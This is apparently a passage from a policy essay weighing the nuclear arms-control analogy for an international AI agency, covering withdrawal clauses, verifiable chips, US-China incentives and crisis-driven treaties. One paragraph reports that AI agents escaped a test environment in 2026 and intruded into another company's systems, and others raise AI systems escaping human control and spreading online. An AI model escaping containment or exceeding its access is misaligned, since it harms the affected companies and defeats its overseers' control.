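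The pace of change in AI makes it harder to get states to join an agency and to keep them in it. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which officials began as a fairly technical law on product safety. Political leaders then noticed how important AI had become and reopened compromises that the officials had settled. Euratom's safeguards agreement took six years to negotiate and bring into force. Over a similar period, governments and their successors could change their minds about AI more than once.

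A member state may also find that it has more to gain by leaving, for example if its companies make a breakthrough that would put it well ahead. Under a withdrawal clause like the NPT's, it could leave three months after giving notice, probably before its rivals could build new data centres. Suppliers could stop sending chips, but the state would keep those it had. Gomes favours chips that can prove what they are running, and some designs would limit work that the owner had not reported. Such chips could keep a state partly under the rules after it left, but Scholefield and colleagues caution that these features need more research and that owners might have to modify or retire existing hardware.

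Governments also disagree about the danger. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that states accepted nuclear controls because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. This objection became weaker in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident did not settle the matter, because people discovered and stopped the intrusion, and it was far less serious than a global catastrophe.

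*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. American leaders who believe they are a year ahead may not feel vulnerable to China, but they could still feel vulnerable to their own AI systems, which is the danger "human control" refers to.

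### Replies to the sceptics

Before the autumn's meetings, Chatham House described discussions of global AI governance as at a standstill and claimed that neither Washington nor Beijing could accept an enforceable agreement. The two governments have since agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, but their actions are still consistent with the claim about enforcement. TechRadar notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI.

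The United States has some incentive to join. American law can restrain American companies, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from losing control of a system that then spreads across the internet. If American leaders take that possibility seriously, they have a reason to want Chinese restraint. In September Bessent said he wanted a shared vision of "common threats", which suggests that some do. Trump's remarks that month suggest that he did not, or not enough to give up any of the American lead.

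Xi's statements are also hard to interpret, because a leader would call for human control of AI whether he feared losing control or wanted to slow a competitor. Trump took the second view, telling reporters that China wanted "to stop our progress". One test would be to propose something that burdened China as much as the United States, such as equal monitoring of each country's largest data centres, and see whether Xi accepted.

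An article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that nuclear arms control is a good framework for AI, but that AI lacks the same leverage because data, methods and talent are spread around the world. It cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American export controls. But a country that can make some advanced chips may not be able to make enough of them, and three years later Huawei's AI chip output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's. Much of the leverage does exist for AI, but the United States and its allies hold it, and an agency could use it only with their consent.

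The article instead proposes restraints that would benefit each country whatever its rivals did, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open. States could easily agree to these, and they would be useful in an emergency. Downs and colleagues would call them shallow, since states would have much the same reason to adopt them without an agreement. The rule on lethal force may also stop serving each country's interest if waiting for a person's authorisation starts causing armies to lose.

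Leicht and Chatham House both expect serious agreements to come only in response to a crisis. Leicht's example is the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford an arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. He advises preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt separately at an emergency summit, and teaching more governments about AI beforehand.

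Miailhe is more hopeful, but his example is similar. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave states only common definitions and a place to compare data, with no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists reported the ozone hole seven weeks later, and states adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. He thinks voluntary steps on AI could likewise lead to binding rules once the evidence is strong enough.

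An incident channel and shared tests would make such a response faster, because officials would already know whom to call and what their instruments could measure. But a crisis might not bring rivals together. If an American AI system caused great damage in China, or the reverse, each government might conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own. A loss of control over AI might also leave no time to act, whereas governments had time after scientists found the ozone hole.
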